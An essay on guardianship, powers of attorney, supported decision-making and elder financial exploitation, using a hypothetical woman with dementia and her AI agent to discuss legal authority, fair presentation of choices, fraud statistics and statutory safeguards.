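If both children have authority over Ruth's investments, her AI agent could receive conflicting orders that are both lawful. For example, the daughter might tell it to keep buying shares while the son tells it to sell them. Section 108 makes the daughter answerable to the son but does not expressly let him overrule her. The agent should not settle the conflict by following the latest message. In Kansas, the son could ask the court for instructions, but it would be better if the original court order stated who controls the agent.

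### Taking control of the AI agent

A guardian with authority over Ruth's money does not automatically get access to the account that runs Ruth's AI agent. Most states have adopted some version of the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), which governs access to a person's electronic records by guardians, representatives and others with similar legal duties. The act probably covers Ruth's instructions to the agent and the agent's record of payments. It does not cover her bank balance, but the guardian's court order can.

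The Act ranks the possible sources of permission:

1. a choice Ruth made in a tool that the company provides for this purpose, separate from its terms of service
2. her directions in a power of attorney or another document
3. the company's terms of service
4. the Act's default rules

If the agent's settings let Ruth name her daughter and change that choice at any time, the choice would override a contrary one in Ruth's power of attorney. If Ruth made no choice, the terms of service could restrict or rule out a guardian's access.

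Under the default rules, a representative can see the content of private messages only if the power of attorney expressly allows it. A guardian cannot demand that content with a guardianship order alone. To see other records, a guardian needs a court order that gives her authority over Ruth's digital assets. Utah Code's *Disclosure of digital assets to conservator or guardian of protected person* (2025) applies its version of these rules to both guardians and conservators.

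The Act dates from 2015 and does not specifically address conversations with an AI agent. If they count as private messages, a daughter with an ordinary power of attorney might learn that Ruth wrote to the agent forty times on Tuesday but not what she asked. The daughter would then lack some of the best evidence of Ruth's wishes and capacity.

The company can choose whether to give a guardian full access, partial access or just a copy of the records, and it need not let her take over Ruth's agreement. She could receive six years of payment records and still be unable to change any instructions. She can ask the company to close the account, but that could also stop the electricity payments.

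A guardian who can't change the agent's instructions could copy the list of bills, arrange to pay them another way, and then tell the bank and broker to cut off the agent. Her authority over Ruth's money lets her do this without the AI company's cooperation. If she cut off the agent before arranging the other payments, Ruth could lose her heating or insurance.

The Act suggests giving companies 60 days to comply with a request, after which the guardian can ask a court to order them to comply. A company may also refuse if it knows that someone has lawfully used the account since the request arrived. That rule suits an account whose owner has died or stopped using it, but Ruth may keep messaging her agent after the guardian makes the request. On a plain reading, the company could then refuse the request until the guardian got a court order.

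Ruth's daughter may already know the password. The Act treats a representative who acts within her duties as an authorized user under state computer-access laws, although federal courts may disagree. But she may not use her authority to impersonate Ruth. If she typed instructions as her mother, the agent would record them as Ruth's own wishes, and someone assessing Ruth later might mistake the daughter's clear messages about bonds for Ruth's. The company should give the daughter a separate login.

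### What proof to require

An AI agent should not hand over control because someone writes "I am Ruth's guardian now" or uploads a document, since Dennis could do either. The company should verify the person's identity and authority outside the conversation, then change the agent's permissions itself. The evidence that the digital assets act requires for access to records is a reasonable minimum for control of payments too.

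| Person asking for control | Evidence | What the company should check |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | Power of attorney and a statement, under penalty of perjury, that it is in effect | Whether it covers the requested action and whether any springing condition has been met |
| Guardian | Certified court order and letters of office | Limits on the guardian's powers and any end date |
| Person carrying out a one-off order | Certified court order | Whether the request matches the transaction the court approved |
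| Relative with no legal appointment | No document is enough | Whether Ruth has capacity to give the relative access herself |

A company can reasonably ask a guardian for both the court order and the letters of guardianship. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2359* (2025) requires guardians appointed in other states to provide certified copies of both to register there. In England and Wales, a company could also check a deputy's name against the public register.

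The company running the agent has to turn the legal limits on a guardian's authority into settings. If a guardian has authority only over investments, the agent should not let her cancel a charity gift made by the person under guardianship. The company should also set an emergency guardian's access to expire when her appointment ends, and check other appointments from time to time, because a court can change a guardian's powers or remove her.

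### Does guardianship remove too much?

The Center for Public Representation, a disability-rights group, told Congress that guardianship is "overused and often abused" and strips people of autonomy and dignity. Kohn and English agree that courts often remove most of a person's legal rights when neither the law nor the person's safety requires it. Critics therefore want courts to try less restrictive support first, including help that lets people make their own decisions.

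But a person needs someone trustworthy to give that help and enough ability to take part. Some people have neither and can no longer sign a power of attorney. Others have a representative who is harming them. In one case described by the Office of the Public Guardian, investigators found it more likely than not that representatives had neglected a person and misused their money. The person was in debt and had suffered significant injuries. The Court of Protection revoked both powers of attorney and appointed a professional deputy. Leaving the representatives in place would have respected the person's original choice but left the person in danger.

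The critics have a strong case against routine full orders, but a much weaker one against guardianship itself. If Ruth has nobody to help her and Dennis is emptying her account, a supervised guardian is probably safer than an AI agent that still takes orders from her. She may still need only a limited order, which an AI agent could make easier to follow by letting her spend a weekly allowance as she likes and sending every investment decision to her guardian.

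## Supported decision-making

In supported decision-making, Ruth makes her own decisions with help from people she has chosen, whereas a guardian would make them for her. A supporter gathers information, explains the options and their consequences, and tells others what the person has decided. If Ruth's roof leaks, her daughter might collect three quotes, explain how they differ, and phone the roofer Ruth picks. The daughter may say that the cheapest roofer looks like a bad choice, but she phones him if Ruth still wants him.

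Most people get help with decisions from friends, accountants and spouses. Supported decision-making laws are meant to give someone who can decide only with help the same legal standing as someone who can decide alone.

### Article 12 and the dispute over substitutes

The basis for supported decision-making in international law is Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. The article recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and it requires states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. *Introduction and Background*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, reports wide agreement that states must therefore provide decision-making support for adults with cognitive disabilities. The United Kingdom has ratified the treaty. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so Article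 12 does not bind American courts, though it has influenced American reforms.

There is much less agreement on whether Article 12 forbids anyone to decide for a disabled adult. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, said in *General comment No. 1* (2014) that it does. The committee distinguishes legal capacity, which is the ability to hold and exercise rights (for example, by selling a house), from mental capacity, which is the decision-making skill that tests like the English one measure. Most legal systems limit a person's legal capacity when their mental capacity fails. The committee objects that these systems discriminate against disabled people in how they apply such tests, and that the tests rely on the assumption that the inner workings of the mind can be assessed. It concludes that states must abolish guardianship, and that offering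 support alongside it is not enough.

The objection about the inner workings of the mind has some merit, since assessors do reach different conclusions about the same person. But the committee's remedy would remove a protection. Suppose Dennis got Ruth to sign over her house when she could no longer understand what a deed was. If courts could not consider her mental capacity, her daughter would have to prove that Dennis had deceived or pressured Ruth to undo the transfer.

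The committee's position is hardest to apply to someone who cannot express a choice even with support. The committee says others should then act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. This is close to substituted judgment. If Ruth's daughter sold the house on that basis, it would be hard to deny that the daughter had made the decision.

Governments that want to keep some form of guardianship can point to Article 12(4), which requires measures relating to legal capacity to be proportional, last for the shortest time possible, and undergo regular review by an independent body. The committee reads these requirements as safeguards for support. They make more sense for measures that restrict people, because there is little reason to limit help to the shortest time possible. The committee's general comments carry weight but do not bind states,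 and some states openly disagree with this one. In August 2026 Ireland told the committee that it would maintain its reservation to the treaty and keep substitute decisions where "necessary" (The Irish Times, *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when 'necessary', UN told*, 2026).

A durable power of attorney is easier to reconcile with the committee's view than guardianship is. *General comment no. 1* originally defined a substitute regime by three features, in a paragraph the UN replaced by corrigendum in 2018: the person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will, and decisions are based on objective best interests. Under that definition, a power of attorney in which Ruth chooses her daughter, who must follow Ruth's known expectations, would not be a substitute regime. But the committee also holds that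 a person should decide when an advance plan takes effect, and that this should not depend on an assessment of mental capacity. A power that takes effect on signing meets that standard, but a springing power does not if it takes effect only after a doctor's finding.

### Laws in Texas, other states and Ireland

The Texas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015) was the first American state law to give these arrangements a formal legal status. An adult with a disability signs an agreement with a supporter in front of a notary or two witnesses. The standard form has yes-or-no boxes for food, clothing and shelter, for physical health, and for managing money, and it includes the statement "My supporter is not allowed to make decisions for me."

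The supporter must act in good faith, stay within the agreement, be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. They may help obtain records, but only those relevant to a decision the agreement covers. Anyone who receives a copy of the agreement must rely on it and is not liable for doing so in good faith. Either side can end the agreement at any time. It also ends if a state agency finds that the supporter has exploited the person, or if a court-appointed guardian takes office.

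The Texas Act is meant for adults who need help with daily decisions but are not legally incapacitated, so it is a poor long-term plan for someone with dementia. Ruth could sign an agreement while her symptoms were mild, but it would not give her daughter power to act for her once Ruth could not decide even with help. Ruth would be safer if she also signed a durable power of attorney, so that her daughter could support her first and represent her later. There is a risk that her daughter will move from supporting Ruth to deciding for her without anyone, including the daughter herself, noticing the change.

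At least 24 states and the District of Columbia had comprehensive laws on supported decision-making agreements by April 2026, according to *State supported decision making laws and court decisions*, an online survey. Hawaii, New Mexico and Utah passed theirs in 2025, and Kansas followed in 2026. At least 40 states mention supported decision-making in their laws, though sometimes only in rules about organ transplants. At least 18 require courts or petitioners to consider it before guardianship.

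Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since April 2023, has three tiers:

- A *decision-making assistant* does much what a Texas supporter does, and the person decides.
- A *co-decision-maker* decides jointly with the person under a registered agreement, and must normally go along with the person's wishes unless serious harm is foreseeable.
- A *decision-making representative*, whom a court appoints, decides for someone who cannot do so even with help.

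The middle tier has no counterpart in Texas and could suit Ruth at 78. Requiring both her signature and her daughter's would protect her from a bad sale if she tends to say yes to everything, and would prevent her daughter from selling anything without her.

The Irish Act is also abolishing wardship for adults, an older system that put a court in charge of a person's affairs. By the end of 2025, advocates had helped 49 wards through the process of leaving, according to the National Advocacy Service's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Courts are still working out when to use the top tier. The Irish Supreme Court found that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles when it appointed a representative for a young woman, as Irish Legal News reported in *Supreme Court: Application to appoint decision-making representative to be re-heard*.

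England and Wales rely on a duty to help people make a decision before treating them as unable to make it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) calls this duty the "support principle". Neither country has a formal role of supporter.

### Evidence, and the lack of it for dementia

There is little evidence on how well supported decision-making works. The Center for Public Representation, the disability-rights group that criticized guardianship before Congress, helped launch the first externally evaluated American pilot in 2014, according to its *Advancing Supported Decision-Making In the United States* (2026). It has since worked on five more pilots in Massachusetts and one in Georgia. In 2015 it represented the first Massachusetts resident to leave guardianship for supported decision-making. Massachusetts still has no law on supported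 decision-making, so people can evidently use it without one.

Reported outcomes from pilots have been good, but much of this work has involved people with intellectual or developmental disabilities. Their abilities are often stable, and they may get better at deciding with practice. Ruth's abilities will decline, so an arrangement that works in March may fail by December. Researchers do not seem to have run a controlled trial of supported decision-making agreements for people with dementia. Such a trial should measure whether people understood their decisions, how much money they lost, and whether their choices began to resemble their supporters' preferences.

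Without such a trial, the best guide to when support will help is which abilities a supporter can supply. Memory is the easiest, since someone with three quotes written on a sheet of paper has much less to remember. Planning is also fairly easy to share. It is much harder to get someone to see that a general warning about scams applies to the person calling her. Support should therefore help most in early dementia, when memory and planning are often the main problems.

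### Undue influence by supporters

A supporter who explains the options can also decide the outcome. If Ruth's daughter describes two of the three roofers and forgets the third, Ruth will choose between those two. Someone with a good memory might ask about the third, but Ruth may not remember him.

Kohn (2021), who helped to draft the 2017 guardianship act, argues that American statutes on supported decision-making give disabled people few new rights. Some also make it harder to hold supporters accountable. North Dakota, for example, protects them from negligence claims by the person they support. Texas imposes stricter duties, but its Act requires no regular reports to a court. If Dennis persuaded Ruth to name him as her supporter, he could show their agreement to her bank, and the bank would have to rely on the agreement unless it had reason to suspect abuse.

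Defenders of supported decision-making can reply that a supporter has less power than a representative or guardian, because a dishonest supporter needs Ruth's agreement every time. They can add that Dennis would influence her anyway, and that an agreement at least gives him a formal role and duties. Both replies are fair for someone who sometimes says no, but if Ruth approves whatever she hears, a supporter has nearly as much power as a representative.

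The committee treats fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation between a supporter and the person they support as signs of undue influence. It wants third parties to be able to challenge a supporter, but insists that any protection must leave people free to take risks and make mistakes. Safeguards therefore can't block Ruth's choices merely because they are unwise, but they can include having a second person explain a large decision to her separately. This might be the most useful safeguard, because neither the supporter nor the second person would control everything she hears.

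Legislators have not settled how supported decision-making should work for financial matters. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) has asked a working group to study how people can conduct financial transactions with a supporter's help and how to protect them from a supporter's conflicts of interest.

### What people with impairments want from AI support

The Texas Act requires a supporter to be an adult individual, so neither an AI agent nor the company behind it can be one. But an agent can do much of a supporter's work as a tool. The committee counts clear information from banks as support, as well as help from people. An agent can explain the same bill as many times as needed, and it could give Ruth a separate explanation to check against her daughter's.

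In the closest study of how such help works in practice, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, examined how 45 people with cognitive impairment used AI systems. Of these, 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. The researchers interviewed 31 of them directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment. Most of the systems answered medical questions, managed health routines, trained memory or offered company. The study identified five ways in which they tried to protect or help their users:

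- *Limiting the AI.* A man who asked about his dizziness got several possible causes and advice to contact a doctor.
- *Involving another person.* A man could not change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan.
- *Keeping the user thinking.* Hints about a drawer helped a man remember where he had put his medicine.
- *Limiting the relationship.* Some systems ended long chats and suggested doing something else.
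- *Showing risks and sharing control.* Notices warned users that the system was recording them, and relatives could change the settings.

Almost all participants with mild impairment found some of these measures restrictive or tiring. One resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself, saying, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Another said the extra steps had turned tasks she could do alone into a burden. People with more severe impairment seemed to need the protection more and object to it less. A man with moderate impairment said limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him.

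The evidence is weaker for severe impairment because it comes entirely from people other than those impaired, and caregivers in the study tended to value safety and oversight. One caregiver reported that a woman "just does whatever she's told". Meng and colleagues warn that people like her may have adapted to the restrictions or lost the ability to complain. They recommend adjusting protections to the user's current state, using signs such as slow replies or frustration. Such signs often mislead, so it would be safer to adjust protections mainly to what is at stake. For example, Ruth should be able to move a reminder without involving a second person, even on a bad day.

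Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, asked what people would want from an agent before and during cognitive decline. They showed storyboards to 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy and to nine pairs, each an older adult with memory problems and a family caregiver. In one storyboard, an agent tells a woman that she has been giving her niece unusually large sums. In another, an agent reports a person's overspending to their spouse.

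The healthy group wanted an agent that stayed in the background and did only what they told it to. Many did not want one yet, but they expected it to know them well if their mental capacity ever declined. The people with memory problems wanted the agent to speak up for them. One 70-year-old woman wanted it written into her legal paperwork so it could help carry out her wishes when she could no longer state them. Caregivers wanted control of the agent because they felt responsible for what happened. One said he would talk things over with it but wanted to make the final choice himself.

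These were reactions to drawings, and only one of the nine people with memory problems had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. Each had a caregiver in the session, which may have discouraged complaints about caregivers. Still, the conflict is real. If Ruth's daughter controls the agent, it can hardly advocate for Ruth against her. Many participants also assumed an agent would have no ulterior motives, which is too trusting when the company behind it may earn a commission.

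Jiaxin An's *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of autonomy: making informed choices, pursuing one's own goals, controlling the agent, and using it responsibly among other people. It also splits a search for health information into stages and notes that an agent can do more or less at each one. When the user is digesting the results, for example, the agent might list them, summarize them, or highlight what it predicts the user will care about. The paper does not test which level older people prefer. But its scheme suggests that Ruth's agent could do all the searching for a roofer and still leave the choice to her. If it highlighted one quote, it would begin to make the choice for her.

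### Presenting one decision to Ruth

Suppose the agent has to ask Ruth about a $4,000 repair to the roof over her bedroom. If it only asks, "Shall I pay $4,000 for the roof?", her answer may have little to do with the roof.

The agent could instead raise the subject in the morning, when she is usually at her clearest, and deal with nothing else. It might show her a photo of the stain on the ceiling and write, "The roof over your bedroom leaks. You can have it repaired, get another price first, or leave it for now." It would then describe each option in the same way:

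- *Repair it.* This costs $4,000 and leaves $57,000 in savings. The roofer can come on Tuesday.
- *Get another price.* This costs nothing and takes about a week. The price may be higher or lower.
- *Leave it.* This costs nothing today. The leak will probably get worse, and the repair may then cost more.

Next, the agent would ask what she would like to do and why. A reason as simple as "I don't want water on my bed" is enough. The agent would then ask her to say in her own words what will happen next. If she thinks the roofer is coming to fix the boiler, the agent should explain again in a different way, perhaps with her daughter there. Once she has chosen, it would read her decision back to her, carry it out and keep a record of what she said.

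For a decision this large, the agent could ask again the next day with the options in reverse order. If Ruth picks the first option both times, her answer depends on the order, and the agent should not treat it as a decision. The agent should not repeat the question for a $30 bill. The participants' complaint about endless questions was reasonable, and a tired person may agree to anything to make the questions stop.

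### When framing becomes steering

No presentation of Ruth's options is completely neutral, because something has to come first and something has to be left out. But the wording can help her compare them instead of pushing her towards one.

| | Helps Ruth decide | Steers her |
|---|---|---|
| The question | "What would you like to do about the roof?" | "Shall I go ahead and get this fixed?" |
| The price | "$4,000, which leaves $57,000." | "Only $4,000." |
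| The risk of waiting | "The leak will probably get worse." | "Your ceiling could fall in." |
| Her daughter's view | "She would repair it. Do you want to hear why?" | "She'll be upset if you don't." |
| No answer | Asks again tomorrow | Asks every hour until she agrees |

The agent can advise Ruth without steering her if she knows that it is giving advice and can hear the reasons. She may well want to know what the agent would do, and a supporter who refused to say would be less useful than a good friend. The agent should give its opinion after the options, and disclose any payment its company would receive from the roofer.

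Omissions are harder to judge, because Ruth needs a short explanation. A reasonable test is whether a missing fact could change her mind. The agent could leave out the roofer's insurance number. If it had to sell shares and pay tax to raise the $4,000, it would have to tell her, even though that makes the explanation longer.

Ruth cannot check whether the order or wording of her options influences her choice, because she sees only one version. The company could check by varying both for many customers and measuring how often each version led them to approve a payment. If approvals rose sharply when "repair it" came first, the order would be influencing people's choices. But the company could also use the experiment to learn how to get more approvals, so someone who doesn't profit from them should see the results.

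## Financial exploitation and the safeguards against it

Dennis, the man Ruth met online, could get money from her through her AI agent even if the agent never steers her towards a payment. If he has already convinced her that he owes a hospital $1,500, the agent can lay out her options fairly, record her answer and send him the money. Ruth's daughter could take money even more easily, because she has a power of attorney that entitles her to move it.

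Either would be financial exploitation, the improper taking or use of a person's money or property. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the part of the US Treasury that collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other firms. Its *Elder Financial Exploitation* divides such exploitation into scams, committed by strangers, and theft, committed by someone the victim knows and trusts. Dennis would count as a scammer even though Ruth trusts him, because she knows him only through the fraud. The distinction matters because a bank that suspects Dennis can phone Ruth's daughter, but that call is useless if the daughter is the thief.

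### How common it is

*Financial Stressors and Resources Associated With Financial Exploitation* (Hall, Moray and colleagues, 2022) reports that general-population surveys find exploitation among 5% to 11% of older adults. A meta-analysis cited in *Financial Fraud against Older People in Hong Kong* estimated that 5.6% of older Americans had experienced fraud or a scam over periods of up to five years. Estimates vary partly because definitions differ. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging*, a 2023 review, describes exploitation as typically committed by someone in a position of trust, while other researchers count only fraud by strangers.

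The share of older people who are defrauded may be rising. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Fraud was reported by 347 of 6,920 respondents (5.0%) in 2008 and 448 of 4,380 (10.2%) in 2022. Part of the increase could come from people becoming readier to call an experience fraud. But the survey counts only people who noticed the fraud, remember it and admit it. Dementia makes fraud harder to notice and remember, and fear of losing their independence discourages many people from admitting it, so the true figure for people with dementia is probably higher.

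### Why the totals disagree

Estimates of the money lost differ far more than estimates of the number of victims. In the national complaint database kept by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, people aged 60 and over reported losing more than $3 billion in 2025, five times as much as in 2020 (Rijo, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, 2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives $7.7 billion for the same age group and year. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) summarizes an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that started from the FBI's data and tried to correct for unreported crime.

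| Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $3 billion | 2025 | Fraud losses that people aged 60 and over reported to the FTC's database |
| $7.7 billion | 2025 | Losses from online crime that people aged 60 and over reported to the FBI |
| About $27 billion | June 2022 to June 2023 | Suspected exploitation of older people that financial firms reported to FinCEN |
| $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion | 2025 | The FTC's estimate of all fraud losses among people aged 60 and over |
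| $148.2 billion | 2025 | The Consumer Federation's estimate of online scams and crimes against people of all ages |

The FTC's reported total is low partly because only 46% of the fraud reports in its database gave the victim's age. In its previous annual report, the FTC (2025) also left most of the FBI's complaints out of its figures for older adults, because the FBI uses different age bands. Adding the FTC and FBI totals could count the same loss twice, since a victim may complain to both agencies. FinCEN's $27 billion includes failed attempts, duplicate reports, and some money that a firm counted both when it entered an account and when it left, so the figure does not measure losses.

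Federal agencies have no shared count of scams. In 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) testified to a Senate committee about the need for a government-wide strategy against scams and about the agencies' separate efforts to compile complaints and estimate losses.

### Correcting for unreported losses

The FTC's estimate has such a wide range because it is unclear how often the victims with the largest losses complain. The agency explained its method using data for 2024. It relied on a study that matched customer records from nine FTC cases with complaints about the same companies. About 2% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher, but none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

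That year, people of all ages reported $154 million in losses under $1,000, $791 million in losses between $1,000 and $10,000, and $11.8 billion in larger losses. The FTC made two calculations:

- *High estimate.* If the database captures 2% of the small losses and 6.7% of everything else, total losses were $154 million ÷ 0.02 plus $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067, or about $196 billion.
- *Low estimate.* If the database captures every loss of $10,000 or more, total losses were $154 million ÷ 0.02 plus $791 million ÷ 0.067 plus $11.8 billion, or about $31 billion.

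Older adults' share of the losses was $81.5 billion on the high estimate and $10.1 billion on the low one. Both estimates treat losses below $10,000 the same way, so the gap comes from how they treat larger losses. The low estimate is almost certainly too low, because it assumes that everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports it, and some victims are too ashamed or confused to do so. The high estimate may well be too high, because people who lose their life savings have more reason to complain than people who lose $1,200. A study of reporting rates among people with very large losses would narrow the range more than collecting additional complaints would.

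Older people who lost $100,000 or more made up 6% of those who reported a fraud loss but accounted for 70% of the money lost, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). Investment scams cost older people the most, at $3.5 billion of the losses reported to the FBI, followed by fake technical support at about $1 billion and romance scams at $584 million.

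In 2024, older people who reported fraud to the FTC were less likely than younger adults to say they had lost money, but those who did lose money lost more. About 74% of older people's reports involved no loss. The median reported loss was $900 for people aged 60 and over and $1,650 for those aged 80 and over.

### Theft by relatives and carers

About 80% of the reports in FinCEN's 2022–23 data concerned scams, and 20% concerned theft by someone the victim trusted. FinCEN warns that this does not necessarily mean scams are more common. Banks can report only what they notice, and when a daughter misuses her mother's card at the usual supermarket, the purchases look like ordinary shopping. Victims may also be reluctant to report their own children.

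Studies that start with victims instead of transactions find that theft by trusted people makes up a larger share of cases. *Trust and Betrayal Trauma in Older Adult Financial Exploitation* (Hall, Lichtenberg and Gomez, 2023) studied 95 clients of a Detroit program that helps older people recover financially. Someone the client trusted was responsible in 32 cases, about a third. But people who seek help are not typical of all victims, and those who depend on the thief for care may be the least likely to come forward.

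Adult children were the suspects in nearly 40% of the theft cases that FinCEN reviewed by hand. Its 2019 analysis also found that relatives and carers were the most frequent suspects. In that analysis, the average theft involved more than twice as much money as the average scam. By 2022–23, scams tended to involve more money than thefts, with an average of $129,483 and a median of $33,499.

*Perpetrator Demographics Associated With Adult Protective Services—Confirmed Financial Exploitation Cases* (Enzler, Reyes-Ortiz and Burnett, 2019) analyzed more than 16,000 reported cases from one state. The odds that investigators confirmed a case were 2.7 times as high if the suspect was a grandchild, 2.6 times as high if the suspect had a history of drug abuse, and 2.3 times as high if the suspect did not live with the victim. Because these figures compare confirmed reports with unconfirmed ones, they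 do not show how likely any grandchild is to steal, and they would be a poor basis for an agent to suspect Ruth's grandchild.

Cases that never reach the authorities may differ from those that do. Chan and Stum (2020), in *Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, mapped 23 families in which a concerned relative described exploitation, most of it unreported. The main perpetrator had usually moved in with the victim, and in 15 families more than one relative took part. A sample of 23 volunteers cannot establish how common this is, but it is a reason not to assume that a second relative will stop the first.

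### What raises and lowers the risk

Cognitive impairment increases the risk of financial exploitation in at least two ways. It weakens the judgment people need to recognize a lie, and it makes them depend on others who may take advantage of them. *Current situation and influencing factors of economic exploitation of the older adult*, a survey of 455 older people, supports the second explanation. Those who needed help with basic tasks, such as washing, or more complex ones, such as shopping, were more likely to have been exploited. The researchers attribute this to dependent people having others handle their money. Exploitation was also more common among people in rural areas and those with little education or a single source of income.

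Feeling financially insecure may also be a warning sign. Leguizamon and colleagues found that people who scored higher on a scale of perceived financial vulnerability in 2018 had greater odds of reporting fraud in 2022 (odds ratio 1.62). Because the scale was completed first, the fraud reported in 2022 is less likely to explain the scores. Earlier fraud could still explain both, since other scammers often contact people who have already lost money to one.

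Duke Han, a neuropsychologist at the University of Southern California who worked on that study, has also concluded that strong social connections can protect people whose financial judgment is declining, according to *Financial Mistakes and Exploitation in Dementia* (Smith, 2026). A friend who hears about Dennis over lunch may ask the question that Ruth did not think of. But Han's 2025 paper on the subject covers middle-aged and older adults without dementia, and it concerns their vulnerability to exploitation, not money they lost. Weak social connections may also be a result of exploitation, because exploiters often cut their victims off from other people.

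Contact with other people protects against exploitation only if some of them are honest. A woman with dementia might see her daughter every day and still be isolated if she sees no one else.

### How representatives abuse powers of attorney

A dishonest representative rarely has to forge anything. The power of attorney gives her access to the accounts, the bank expects her to use them, and the principal may no longer read the statements. She can pay herself, add her name to an account or a deed, or sell property to a friend for less than it is worth. Some representatives plan this from the start. Others begin by borrowing, or come to see an expected inheritance as already theirs, and a few never keep their own money separate from the principal's.

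Nobody knows how many people who hold a power of attorney use it to exploit the person they act for. The United States keeps no register of these powers, so the rate of abuse cannot be calculated. In England and Wales, the Office of the Public Guardian accepted 3,645 concerns for investigation in 2025–26, roughly one for every 1,600 powers registered by 2023. This ratio is only a crude guide, because the investigations also covered deputies and many found nothing wrong.

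### Safeguards in the Uniform Power of Attorney Act

The Uniform Power of Attorney Act is meant to limit abuse, mainly through four sections, without making courts supervise every representative. No study seems to have compared abuse rates in states with and without these sections, so the case for each rests on how it is expected to work.

#### Express grants for dangerous powers

Under section 201, a representative needs express permission in the document to make gifts, create or change a trust, change who inherits an account or an insurance policy, add a joint owner with a right to inherit, or delegate her authority. A grant of "all powers" does not cover these acts, which are the ones that can most easily empty Ruth's accounts or change her plans for after her death.

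By default, section 217 caps gifts at the annual federal gift-tax exclusion, which is $19,000 per recipient in 2026, even when the document expressly grants the power to make them. Under section 201(b), a representative who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant may not use these powers to benefit herself unless the document allows it. If Ruth appointed Dennis, he could not lawfully give himself her money merely because the document permitted gifts. The rule does not restrict her daughter in the same way, although adult children are the most frequent suspects in theft. The drafters made the exception because parents commonly want to keep giving to their children.

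The section works best when a bank or land registry reads the document before acting. It does little to stop a representative who misuses a debit card, because no one checks each purchase against the power of attorney. It also fails if the principal signs whatever she is given. The Act's standard form asks her to initial each dangerous power separately and warns that granting these powers could significantly reduce her property, but a trusting person may initial every line.

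#### Court review

Section 116 lets a court review what a representative has done. The principal, her spouse, parents and descendants, her likely heirs, her carer, a protective agency, and anyone else with a sufficient interest in her welfare can ask for a review. A bank asked to accept the power can also request one. The court can order the representative to account for the money. Under section 117, a representative who has broken the Act must restore the property to the value it would have had without the violation and repay the legal costs she charged to it.

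This list is deliberately wide, because the victim is often the person least able to complain. But someone on it must first become suspicious, and a relative with no access to the records may have little to show a lawyer. By the time a judge orders repayment, the representative may have spent the money. Ruth can also have the case dismissed while she is still able to revoke the power. This protects her from meddling relatives, but also shields an exploiter who has won her loyalty.

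#### A second representative

Ruth could appoint her son alongside her daughter. Unless the document says otherwise, each could then act alone. Under section 111(d), a representative who actually knows that another has breached their duties, or is about to, must tell the principal and, if she is incapacitated, take reasonable steps to protect her. If Ruth's son knew and did nothing, he would be liable for the foreseeable losses he could have prevented.

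The duty begins only with actual knowledge, so the son does not have to inspect his sister's records and can avoid liability by never looking. Appointing two representatives also doubles the number of people who can take the money, and the families in Chan and Stum's study suggest that relatives sometimes take it together. A principal who wants one child to check the other should therefore say so in the document and require regular statements. She could instead require both to approve large payments, though this would cause delays when one of them is on holiday.

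#### Refusing a suspicious power

Because banks used to refuse valid powers of attorney so often, section 120 can require them to pay the representative's legal costs if they refuse one without a permitted reason. A bank can refuse if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or does not cover the transaction, or if it knows that the representative's authority has ended. It can also refuse if it has reported to adult protective services that the representative may be abusing the principal, or knows that someone else has made such a report.

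The last of these lets a cautious bank refuse a power of attorney on the basis of a good-faith report of abuse, without having to prove the abuse. It is much less useful after the bank has accepted the power of attorney, because once the daughter has online access, she does not present the document again for each payment, and no employee has an occasion to refuse.

### Adult protective services

Adult protective services are the state or local agencies that investigate reports that vulnerable adults have been abused, neglected or exploited. Many states require certain professionals to make these reports, and some require everyone to. A caseworker visits the person, interviews others, and decides whether the evidence confirms the report. The agency can arrange help at home, refer the case to the police, or ask a court to appoint a guardian. It generally cannot recover lost money itself, and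 an adult who has capacity can refuse its help.

Banks do not always make these reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* examined the reports that financial firms sent to the Treasury between 2013 and 2017, which numbered more than 180,000 and involved over $6 billion. Fewer than a third mentioned that the firm had also told a local, state or federal authority. A report to the Treasury can help detectives later, but it does not stop a payment or get anyone to check on Ruth.

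Enzler and colleagues' data show which reports investigators confirmed, but not whether the victims were better off afterwards. To judge the agencies, researchers would need to follow victims and find out how much money they recovered, whether the exploitation stopped, and whether they were placed under a guardianship they did not want.

### Holds by brokers and banks

A hold stops money before it leaves an account, when it is easiest to protect. Rule 2165 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, allows a firm to place a hold on a withdrawal if it reasonably believes that someone has exploited the customer, is doing so, or will try to. Since 2022, firms may also delay the purchase or sale of securities. The rule covers customers aged 65 and over, and younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

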